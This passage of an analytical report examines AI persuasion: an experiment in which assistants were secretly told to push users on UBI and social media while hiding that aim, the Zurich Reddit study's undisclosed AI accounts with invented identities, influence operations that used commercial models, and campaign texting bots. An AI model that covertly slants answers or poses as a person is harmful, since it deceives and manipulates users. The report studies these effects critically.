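| People who saw any mention of UBI | 60% | 0.057 | about 6 times |
| People who met an argument for the assigned side, among those who took the final survey | 51% | 0.068 | about 5 times |
| People who met an argument for the assigned side, in the whole stealth group | 44% | 0.077 | about 5 times |

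Velez and colleagues' own estimate, 0.068, is the most consistent of these figures. The stealth effect of 0.034 comes only from people who answered the final survey, so the exposure rate should come from the same people. That rate is 51 percent, the difference in exposure between the stealth group and the others. The 44 percent includes participants who dropped out and had fewer chances to meet an argument, so the estimate based on it, 0.077, is a little too high.

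On any of these definitions, exposure explains a factor of about two and leaves a factor of five or six unexplained. Sampling error does not explain all of the remaining gap, because the interval around 0.068 runs from zero to 0.136, and even its upper end is less than two fifths of the overt effect.

The division assumes that the secret instruction worked only through the conversations counted as exposure, which is doubtful. Some people in the stealth group saw a mention of UBI that was too hedged to count as an argument for the assigned side. The 0.068 figure is too high if those mentions also persuaded people a little, and too low if they backfired because an assistant meant to criticize UBI listed its benefits. The instruction could also have slanted answers about taxes or welfare that never mentioned UBI. It is safer to assume that the instruction kept nobody from seeing an argument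 for the assigned side, since unmodified assistants almost never made one.

A harder problem is that the amount of exposure varied. One exposed person might have read two sentences in August, while another might have had five such conversations in September. When people receive different amounts of a treatment, there is no longer a single effect to estimate and the usual calculation can be biased, according to *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a methods guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments. The 0.068 is best read as a rough average over different small amounts of exposure, among people who happened to talk to an assistant about money and work.

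### What else differed between stealth and overt persuasion

The remaining fivefold gap reflects several differences between the two treatments, and the experiment did not vary them one at a time.

One difference between the stealth and overt conversations is the amount of argument. Sentences naming UBI came to 54 words in a typical stealth conversation that raised it, and 212 words in the overt chat. Exposed people had an average of 2.7 conversations with an argument for the assigned side, which suggests a total of around 150 words over eight weeks. By this rough count, they read about 70 percent as many words of argument as the overt group, but their views moved only about a fifth as far. The count probably understates how much argument the overt group read, since many sentences in a long argument about UBI don't name it. It also ignores how concentrated the argument was. A remark at the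 end of a reply about something else gets less attention than an exchange in which the user objects and the chatbot answers.

The stealth effect was no larger among people predicted to get more exposure, though it should have been if dose were the main reason. Velez and colleagues made these predictions by replaying each person's conversations from the first four weeks under the secret instruction and estimating how often the assistant would raise UBI. This avoided comparing people who had behaved differently during the experiment. The third of the stealth group with the highest predictions later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third.

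The researchers take this as a sign that the arguments did little even when people received them. But the test could not have detected a modest benefit from extra conversations. If each conversation added an equal share of the 0.034 SD, the highest third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the lowest, and the confidence interval easily includes a difference of that size. The interval does make a large effect from one more passing remark unlikely.

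The overt group answered the UBI questions within minutes of the conversation, while someone in the stealth group could have seen the argument weeks earlier. In the 24 hours before the final survey, about a quarter of the people who took it had written something that gave the assistant an opening to bring up UBI. Among them, the stealth effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD after adjusting for exposure. This is about two fifths of the overt effect. When the researchers extended the window to seven days, the adjusted effect fell to 0.087 SD.

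These estimates are consistent with passing arguments having a noticeable effect that fades within days. They do not prove it, because people who discussed money or work the day before a survey may change their minds more or less easily than others.

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first, which would have shown how much of the overt effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. The tenfold comparison is therefore between a fresh overt effect and a stealth effect that had mostly had time to fade. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the same were true here, the overt effect would have shrunk to about 0.14 SD, which is still twice the exposure-adjusted stealth effect and four times the unadjusted one.

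The survey setting may have inflated the overt effect as well. The overt group answered the same three questions right before and after a chatbot challenged their view, so they could easily guess what result the researchers hoped for. The control group got no such hint because their conversation was about autumn. An unknown share of the 0.36 SD may therefore come from participants being polite or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

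The size of the effect also depends on who the participants are. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested both of the platform's models on 1,000 people from Prolific, the online survey company. A single conversation about UBI moved them by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.36 SD among the voters. The voters had already been answering questions about UBI for weeks, which may have settled their opinions, or people who take surveys regularly may be more responsive. Either way, the Prolific test rules out the explanation that the platform's models were unable to argue about UBI.

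### The social media test

Secrecy could also explain the gap, since the purpose of the overt chat was plain. An additional test that Velez and colleagues ran in late July, before the UBI experiment, makes this less likely.

In that test, the researchers randomly gave the assistants of all 4,423 participants one of two secret instructions. One was to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms and never reveal this aim. The other was to give a balanced account. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The persuasion was still covert, but unlike in the UBI experiment, everyone had a reason to bring up the subject.

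The one-sided instruction moved opinions by 0.168 SD toward a favourable view of social media, about five times the effect of stealth persuasion about UBI. The comparison group had also discussed social media, but with an assistant that mentioned both benefits and harms, so the measured effect might have been larger against a group that had no conversation.

The one-sided assistant mainly changed people's beliefs about harm. They became less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful for mental health, or that too much of it harms young people. They hardly changed their minds about whether it keeps friends and family connected or should be banned for children under 16.

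Three weeks after the first measurement, the effect was 0.101 SD, or 60 percent of the original. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for most of the following weeks. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it had fallen to a statistically insignificant 0.03 SD. The effect on the belief about scientists lasted longest. The researchers did not register this test in advance, and only about half to two thirds of participants answered each survey.

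Fading at this rate can't explain the whole difference between stealth and overt persuasion about UBI. A loss of 40 percent over three weeks would reduce the overt effect from 0.36 SD to about 0.22 SD, still three times the exposure-adjusted stealth effect. Much of the remaining difference is probably because the UBI arguments were short and incidental.

### What users noticed

The stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.120 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it (by 0.113 SD in each case). These differences are little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale and only just statistically significant. Persuasion was much more obvious in the overt chat, which people rated 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than the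 conversation about autumn.

Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost, because users who sense it may leave. They base this on what people said they would do. Neither actual use nor trust in the assistant fell measurably. However, participants were paid for ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason to stay that ordinary customers don't have.

A stronger instruction would probably make people like the replies less. The researchers took 437 opening messages that the assistant had answered with a mention of UBI and generated new replies to them under the overt instruction. They then scored both sets of replies with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The stealth replies scored 0.41 SD higher. When the overt version did not raise UBI, the scores were about equal, so its lower scores came from the open advocacy.

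### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because in ordinary use a chatbot cannot make people sit through a persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, had similarly argued nearly three months earlier that persuading someone is easy compared with getting their attention. The experiment supports this view for one kind of influence, a hidden instruction that tells a general assistant to make brief remarks about a policy. Applying the overt effect to all the assistant's users would have overestimated the result by a factor of ten.

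Several features of the design probably made stealth persuasion easier than it would be in practice. The researchers paid people to use the assistant often, chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and changed the platform to bring up economics more. They expect smaller effects on a polarizing issue or in a prominent election. An assistant may also have few chances to persuade voters during an election campaign. Only 0.74 percent of conversations on the platform during the eight weeks concerned the November 2026 midterm elections, even though all the participants were registered voters and most had voted before.

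The payments could also have had the opposite effect. Someone who opens a tenth conversation on Sunday evening to earn $4 may read the reply less carefully than someone with a real question. The experiment did not measure how common this was.

Other features of the test limited stealth persuasion. The instruction allowed only one or two persuasive sentences per conversation, and a filter removed some of those. A company could allow more, train the model on past conversations to find out which remarks work, or influence which sources the assistant finds and cites. Participants had also known the assistant for only about a month, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. The 0.034 SD is therefore an estimate for a cautious operator using a simple method, and should not be read as an upper limit on covert persuasion.

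Covert influence can be much stronger when people are already thinking about the subject. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the information scientist Mor Naaman and colleagues asked more than 2,500 people to write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some received AI writing suggestions that secretly favoured one side. Their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to that side on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of them called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

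That is close to the 0.49 points from the overt conversation about UBI and roughly ten times the 0.05 points from stealth persuasion, although the studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found a similar pattern in shopping. When a chatbot promoted sponsored books while hiding its intent, 40.7 percent of people chose one, compared with 22.4 percent when a search page merely ranked sponsored books near the top. The researchers set the task in both studies, so the results are weak evidence of how often people would give an AI such an opportunity, but they do show that an AI can persuade people while hiding its aim.

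This affects how far the UBI result extends. An assistant has few chances to influence a user's view of a policy they never think about. It has far more when they ask it to draft a letter to a legislator, summarize a ballot measure or compare two products, and it can slant its answer without changing the subject.

A small average effect can also matter if it reaches enough people. For example, if ten million voters used an assistant that shifted support for a ballot proposal by 1 percentage point, that would be 100,000 votes. Naaman remarks that flipping an election could take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. Velez and colleagues also accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. But the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to use as a forecast, and it comes from an experiment that paid people to use a platform redesigned to encourage talk about economics.

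An effect of this size would also be hard to notice from outside. Ordinary changes in opinion would hide a shift of 1 percentage point, and even the 2,566 people in this experiment's final comparison were too few to distinguish it from zero. A week before the paper appeared, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong results from studies have not carried over to the real world, since nobody can point to AI persuasion working there. That inference is reasonable for dramatic effects, but not for one this small.

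An assistant's replies are easier to check than its users' opinions. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could regularly send an assistant the same questions and look for a new slant. Such audits would work less well on an assistant like theirs, which brought up UBI in about one conversation in thirty and chose its side according to what each user already believed.

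## Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit and in influence operations

Unlike the voters in the eight-week experiment, who had consented, the people in an earlier field experiment did not know that they were interacting with an AI or taking part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran Reddit accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users but posted AI-generated comments. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish a paper, so the main source for their results is an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

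### A forum that rewards persuasion

The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge at least part of the opinion. Posters who find a comment convincing enough to reconsider give it a "delta", named after the mathematical symbol for change. The researchers measured persuasion by the share of comments that received a delta.

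A discussion reproduced in the abstract shows that different kinds of replies can earn a delta. A poster wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages. One commenter warned that this would cause resentment among colleagues, and the poster awarded a delta with thanks for pointing out overlooked factors. Another commenter's first reply met with disagreement, but the second, which proposed raising pay for all teachers, also earned a delta. The first delta may mean only that the poster had learned of a new objection.

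*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) treats these awards as public signals that someone has revised a belief. That is reasonable for comparing one comment with another, but a delta doesn't show how much a view changed. It can mark a complete reversal, a concession on a detail or courtesy toward someone who wrote a good reply. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they believed. They had also come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, so their response is a poor guide to how people react when a stranger argues with them uninvited.

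### How the accounts produced a comment

The researchers' software first set aside posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which some of the models lacked. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, keeping the groups similar in topic and readability:

- Generic: the models saw only the post's title and text.
- Personalization: the models also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had inferred these from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
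- Community aligned: the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The generic and personalized replies came from a mix of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In every condition, the software generated 16 drafts for each reply. An AI judge then compared the drafts in pairs, eliminating one from each pair until a single draft remained. An account posted it after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes.

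| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95 percent confidence interval | Percentile among regular commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99th |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98th |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88th |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | |

The percentiles compare each condition with people who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment.

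The experiment randomly assigned each post to one of three AI conditions, so the comparisons among those conditions are the most trustworthy part of the results. Comments personalized to the post's author did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, but with roughly 160 posts in each group, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. The experiment therefore neither shows that personalization helps nor rules out a useful benefit. The far larger British survey experiments found only a slight benefit.

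Training on past successes seems to have made comments less persuasive, although it had helped in the British experiments. The community-aligned comments earned deltas about half as often as the others. The results may differ because the Zurich team trained a model to imitate successful human comments, while the British team selected among a chatbot's own replies. The Zurich conditions also used different models from one another, so the training may not explain the lower rate.

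### One comment per discussion

In the released comments, the accounts rarely posted more than once in a discussion, although news reports often described them as debating with users. After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the accounts' comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed this archive, which contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions. At most 17 comments, about 1 percent, can have been posted in a discussion where one of the accounts had already commented.

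The archive may be incomplete, since The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. But even if all the missing comments were follow-ups, follow-ups would be only 15 percent of the total. The procedure in the abstract also ends when the winning draft is posted, with no step for answering the author's response.

The experiment therefore tested single messages, each written in reply to a particular person's post, rather than multi-turn conversations. It can't show how well an AI handles objections, keeps someone engaged or changes its approach when an argument fails.

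Human commenters, by contrast, could continue the discussion. The researchers counted a person's opening comment as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the replies beneath it, so the second commenter on teacher pay would have counted as a success. The AI comments did better even though this rule favoured the humans.

### How far the AI outperformed people

The Zurich researchers concluded that their AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. But they compared the AI with whoever had chosen to comment, including people who wrote a quick sentence, rather than randomly assigning some posts to human writers.

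The political scientist Kevin Munger objects to this comparison in *do not worry about ethical implications*. He points out that the researchers controlled for neither effort nor truth, and that very few users would write as much as a language model can. The median AI comment in the archive has 226 words, and each posted comment was chosen from 16 drafts. Munger therefore calls the percentile rankings meaningless. They have some practical meaning, because an operator who can produce careful comments all day has an advantage over volunteers with little time. But they can't show that the AI argued better than a person making the same effort. The later experiments with paid debaters and canvassers are much better evidence on that question.

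The AI also had the advantage of being able to invent a life story. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 percent of the comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity in the first person, and 65 percent appealed to personal experience. A language model classified the comments, so the percentages are approximate. Most human replies in earlier samples from the forum made no claim to authority of any kind. People who post their opinions on policing or medicine may well give extra weight to someone who claims firsthand experience. The researchers did not compare comments with and without invented experience, so nobody knows how many of the deltas depended on it.

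The size of the human baseline is uncertain too. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) puts the typical share of counterarguments that earn a delta at 10 to 15 percent. Compared with that range, 17 or 18 percent would be a modest improvement and 9 percent would be below average. The two baselines probably cover different selections of comments. The Zurich researchers counted all direct replies, and a late reply to a crowded discussion is unlikely to earn a delta however good it is. They report that their results held after they adjusted for how quickly a comment appeared.

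### The deleted posts

Munger's most serious statistical objection is about missing data. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts during the evaluation, but 583 later disappeared from the forum, and the researchers analysed only the remaining 478. Deletion happened after the AI commented, so it could be related to how the discussion went. For example, an author who lost interest might be more likely to delete a post and less likely to give a delta. Munger argues that if the AI did best on the posts that survived, the missing data could explain the entire effect.

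The data do not support such a strong conclusion. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 478 posts yielded roughly 70 deltas. Even if the AI had earned no deltas on the deleted posts, its success rate across all 1,061 posts would have been 6.6 percent, more than twice the human baseline.

Dropping the deleted posts probably did inflate the AI's results, though. According to The Decoder, the accounts earned 137 deltas with their 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7 percent. Subtracting the analysed posts leaves about 67 deltas for some 1,300 other comments, or 5 percent, which is a third of the average rate in the analysed sample. Some of these comments may have come from accounts whose posts Reddit had hidden, in which case nobody could have awarded them deltas. The researchers don't say whether they left deleted posts out of the human baseline, so it isn't possible to calculate a corrected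 ratio.

The deletions also weaken the comparison among the AI conditions. Randomization made the three groups similar at the start, but they may no longer have been similar after more than half the posts were deleted. The abstract does not report how many posts were deleted in each condition.

The experiment also had no comparison group of posts that the accounts left alone. Its results therefore show how often AI comments received credit for persuasion, but not how many additional minds they changed. A post on this forum attracts many replies, and an author who gave a delta to an AI might otherwise have given it to a person who made the same point later. The researchers could have tested for this by withholding AI comments from a random third of the posts and comparing the share of authors in each group who awarded a delta to anyone.

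### Whether anyone noticed

The Zurich researchers report that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and suggest that networks of AI-run accounts could blend into online communities. The lack of complaints is weak evidence for this, because the forum restricts accusations against other commenters. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to explain that users could discuss fake AI accounts in the announcement's comments without breaking this rule.

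Reddit's own systems, however, flagged most of the accounts. Vivian Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, a Washington Post article, that the researchers started with 34 accounts and that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks. Those accounts could still read the forum, but other users could not see their posts. Reddit may have reacted to the accounts' behaviour rather than to their prose.

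### The ethics dispute

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), where they objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI content. The moderators said they would have refused permission. They also listed some of the invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

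The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but defended the experiment. They argued that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, that a member of the team had reviewed every comment for harm, and that the research question was important enough to justify the breach. Their main argument was that participants had to be unaware of the experiment, because people who have consented to a persuasion study are more guarded than the targets of a real covert campaign.

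The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its users. That method can compare how convincing different replies seem to paid readers or to another model, but it can't show whether the person who wrote the original post would have been convinced. The researchers therefore had a real reason to hide that the comments came from an AI. That reason doesn't seem to justify letting the accounts claim experiences of sexual violence, since the researchers could have forbidden such claims and still hidden the AI's involvement.

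Ethical review did little to restrain the researchers. According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee had approved the study. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that its advice was not binding. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. According to the moderators, the researchers had originally planned to use arguments based on values and switched to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

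Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. The university formally warned the lead researcher. It had told the moderators that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important, but within days of the public announcement, the researchers themselves decided not to publish.

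That decision met one of the moderators' main demands, since they feared that publication would encourage similar studies. It also means that the accuracy of the findings will probably never be fully assessed, as The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) observes. The released comments aren't labeled by condition, so outsiders can't recalculate the three success rates from them.

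### Covert accounts run by influence operations

The Zurich team wanted to know how people respond to covert AI accounts run by someone with worse intentions. Such accounts exist, and the best public descriptions of them come from the companies whose models they use. In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That total includes networks used for scams and hacking as well as influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them.

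Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the operation with the most contact with real users. A commercial service used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote replies in suitable languages and decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts. None of their content went viral, but the operator seemed to want long-term engagement more than virality.

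This is closer to repeated contact than anything in the Zurich experiment. But "engaged with" can mean a single like, and Anthropic doesn't report how many people replied, how long any exchange lasted or whether anyone's opinion changed.

OpenAI's 2026 reports describe operations that mostly failed to attract an audience. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that posted comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills and criticizing American tariffs. Most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that posted AI-generated replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, usually asking them to follow its channel. Typical posts received few views, although the operation's channels on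 the messaging app Telegram generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread across platforms and into real audiences. The Chinese operations fell into Category One, with activity on one platform and no sign of spread. The Russian operation reached the lower end of Category Three, with activity on several platforms and some signs of reaching real audiences. OpenAI says the Chinese campaigns did not appear to shift public opinion.

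Better writing may do little to extend an operation's reach. In a February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, OpenAI attributes engagement mainly to other factors, notably the popularity of the accounts that posted the material. The Zurich accounts had a much easier task because the people posting on r/ChangeMyView were already waiting for replies.

The threat reports can't show that covert AI accounts are generally ineffective. A provider can see what an operator asked its model to write and can look for the resulting posts, but it doesn't know what readers believed before and after reading them. It also reports only the operations it has caught. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes Chinese models that operators run on their own computers, where an American provider would not see them. A small network that kept up friendly conversations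 for months would be harder to detect and more likely to persuade than the accounts that posted slogans about electricity prices.

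## Campaign chatbots that text voters

In 2026, dozens of US election campaigns used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters. Unlike covert influence operations, campaigns want voters to know which candidate a message supports. The conversations involved a decision that matters, because the recipients were about to vote. But almost everything known about these conversations comes from the companies that sell the software and the groups that paid for it.

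### How AI texting works

US campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle. In peer-to-peer texting, volunteers use a platform to send the messages and answer the replies, and answering is most of the work. Tom Carroll points out in *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies* that even a low reply rate can bring in thousands of messages within a short time. Carroll has an interest in the problem because he is chief executive of Convos, which sells AI to answer those replies.

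A person still writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, according to Republican strategist Eric Wilson in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. The AI takes over when the recipient replies. Convos advises campaigns to keep the first text short, with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Carroll told NPR that the AI answers replies within 30 seconds, in any language.

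A campaign sets up the AI by giving Convos the candidate's biography, policy positions and event details, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the agents as large language models, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which vendors load with campaign-approved material and instruct on how to engage voters. Vendors say they "train" the AI on this material, but a few web pages and speeches are far too little to teach a program to converse. When Carroll says that Convos relies only on its client's data, he most likely means that the model takes its facts about the race from the client's documents.

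This restriction keeps the AI on message but doesn't guarantee accuracy, and it means voters hear only one side. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win works for progressive campaigns, told NPR that a chatbot could give false information, or that users could lead it to say "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. One competing product does speak as the candidate. Mitchell (2026), in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*, reports that it builds a persona from the candidate's platform, voting record and approved messages, and passes sensitive or complicated exchanges to human staff.

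Campaigns buy these systems for more than persuasion. The agents also record what voters care about, which helps campaigns decide what to say next. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters because he wanted people to feel heard. A campaign may find these uses worth the money even if the conversations change nobody's vote, so growing sales are weak evidence that AI texting persuades people.

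Sales seem to be growing. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July. Nobody has a reliable count for the whole industry, partly because many clients don't want to be named. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that candidates want to protect their "secret sauce" and are unsure how the public will react.

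### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

One of the best-documented cases is the April 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a political committee aligned with the Democrats, hired Convos to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The committee was independent of Taylor's campaign, whose spokesperson said the campaign could not control outside groups.

Joe Bachman, a cofounder of the committee, told Wisconsin Public Radio that less than two months before the election, most residents still didn't know whom to vote for (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). The committee therefore texted voters it had identified as undecided. One message asked whether they had questions about Taylor's record, introduced the sender as a "virtual assistant" and invited them to reply at any time before Tuesday's vote.

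According to Defend Our Courts, more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports a similar number, more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. But a response isn't necessarily a conversation, since it could be a single message asking "who is this?" or telling the sender to stop. Neither outlet reports how many messages people exchanged with the AI or whether the total includes requests to stop.

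Taylor won by a large margin and would probably have won without the chatbot. There was no comparison group, so there is no way to tell from the result whether the chatbot had any effect. In 2025 the same committee raised $5 million to support three justices in Pennsylvania, and all three won, but that result also lacks a comparison group.

### How far the average recipient could have moved

The sponsor's figures are enough for a rough calculation of how much the conversations could have achieved. About 0.9 percent of recipients replied. Suppose each conversation moved a voter 4 points on a 100-point scale of support, about as far as the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters in the 2024 survey experiment. The average shift across everyone who received a text would then be:

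4 × (10,000 ÷ 1,100,000) ≈ 0.04 points

This counts only the conversations and assumes that the first text had no effect on people who didn't reply. Even if twice as many people had replied, the average would have been only 0.07 points.

In the 2024 experiment, a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for her by 2.1 percentage points. The same effect on 10,000 people in Wisconsin would have gained Taylor about 210 votes, which could decide a very close election but would be too few to notice in most.

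Other vendors' figures suggest similar or higher reply rates. In its account of Vector Political, NPR says that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. But Santalucia told NPR that the company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts.

Both figures could be right if the company texted the same people repeatedly. With 25,000 conversations, a 5 percent response rate would mean that 500,000 people got an average of five texts each. Many responses may also have been too short for the company to count as conversations. All these numbers come from sellers or their clients, who benefit when voters appear eager to talk.

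| Basis for the reply rate | Share who reply | Average shift if a conversation moves people 4 points | Average shift if it moves them 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, sponsor's figures | 0.9% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Vector Political, conversations per text sent | about 1% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Vector Political, low end of response rate | 5% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Vector Political, high end of response rate | 10% | 0.40 | 1.00 |

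The last column uses the shift among opposition voters in the Canadian and Polish experiments. The average varies by a factor of about 25 across the table, mostly because the number of people who reply is uncertain. Estimates of the cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot, such as the $48 to $75 reported in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), are therefore only as reliable as their assumptions about who will take part.

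Even the 4-point assumption may be too high for text messages. The typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' expert persuader experiments lasted six turns and 14 minutes, which they say is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. According to NPR, only 10 to 20 percent of the people who engage with Vector Political's agents exchange ten or more texts. If the same was true in Wisconsin, 1,000 to 2,000 people had a conversation about as long as those in the experiments.

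Texts are also short, which may remove some of the AI's advantage, as limits on length and speed together did in the contest with the debaters. A campaign's AI can reply quickly, but sending 300 words at a time would mean abandoning the brief style that Convos recommends.

On the other hand, the committee texted people it believed were undecided, who may have been easier to persuade than the committed voters in the 2024 experiment. The judicial candidates were also less familiar than Harris and Trump, so one new fact about Taylor could have mattered more. For both reasons, the effect of a conversation could be well above 4 points, but about 99 percent of recipients never had one.

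In The Spokesman-Review, the disinformation researcher Ethan Porter predicted that it would be very hard to get people even to engage with persuasive chatbots outside experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content usually varies much more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them. For a campaign with a 1 percent reply rate, raising that rate to 2 percent would do as much as doubling the AI's persuasiveness.

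### What a randomized test would need

No one appears to have published a randomized test of AI campaign texting before the November 2026 election or in the month after it. The table therefore combines reply rates from the field with effects measured in paid surveys, on the assumption that people who answer a campaign text respond to an AI much as survey participants do. People who reply could be more interested in the election than survey participants, angrier about the text, or already leaning toward the candidate.

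Campaigns could run such a test fairly easily because they already have a list of voters. They could leave a random part of the list untexted, then use public voting records to compare turnout between the two groups. Those records show who voted but not for whom, so measuring support for a candidate would require a survey.

A survey comparing everyone texted with everyone not texted could not practically detect an effect as small as 0.04 points. It would need about 6 million people in each group, more than the number of voters in Wisconsin, under the same assumptions as the sample-size example at the start of this report.

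Randomizing people after they reply would be much more efficient. Half could talk to the AI, while the other half got a standard answer or a volunteer. With 5,000 repliers in each group, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points if everyone answered a follow-up survey. If only one in ten answered, the difference would have to be about 4.4 points for the same chance of detection. This would measure how much the AI adds among people willing to reply. In the calculation for Wisconsin, that figure has to come from survey experiments.

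Randomizing after the reply would miss any effect of the first text, which every recipient gets and many will read without answering. That text might remind them of the election, make Taylor's name more familiar, or annoy them. Stefanie Party, an Ohio voter who sometimes gets five political texts a day, told NPR that they make her "super, super annoyed" and that she can't tell who sends them. A complete test would therefore need to compare people who get no text, people who get a text with ordinary replies, and people who get the same text with an AI answering.

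### Text messages and turnout

The closest evidence from a real election comes from ordinary text messages. A 2026 study by the political scientist Katherine Haenschen and colleagues examined messages sent before the 2018 midterm elections. According to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*, the texts increased turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 voters per 1,000 people, compared with a control group that received none.

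This is about a tenth of the average increase from door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998. Texting is far easier to do on a large scale, so a small effect can still produce many extra votes. If the Wisconsin texts had raised turnout by 0.25 points, about 2,750 more people would have voted.

Extra voters help a candidate only if most support her. If those 2,750 people had split 55 to 45 in Taylor's favour, they would have added 275 votes to her margin. The opening texts could therefore have mattered about as much as all the AI conversations, which might have won Taylor around 210 votes. Both figures are illustrative. The 2018 messages were meant to get people to vote, whereas the Wisconsin texts invited undecided people to ask about a candidate. Nobody knows whether the Wisconsin texts affected turnout.

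The 2018 result may also overstate how well campaign texting works in 2026. Jessica Alter, who cofounded an organization that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Apple and other companies have since added filters that can keep campaign texts out of a phone's main inbox.

Who sends a message may matter more than how well it is written. Hackenburg and colleagues note that texts between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and cite research on friends texting friends before the same 2018 election. A volunteer can text friends, but a campaign's AI has no existing relationship with the voters it contacts.

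### What campaigns have to disclose

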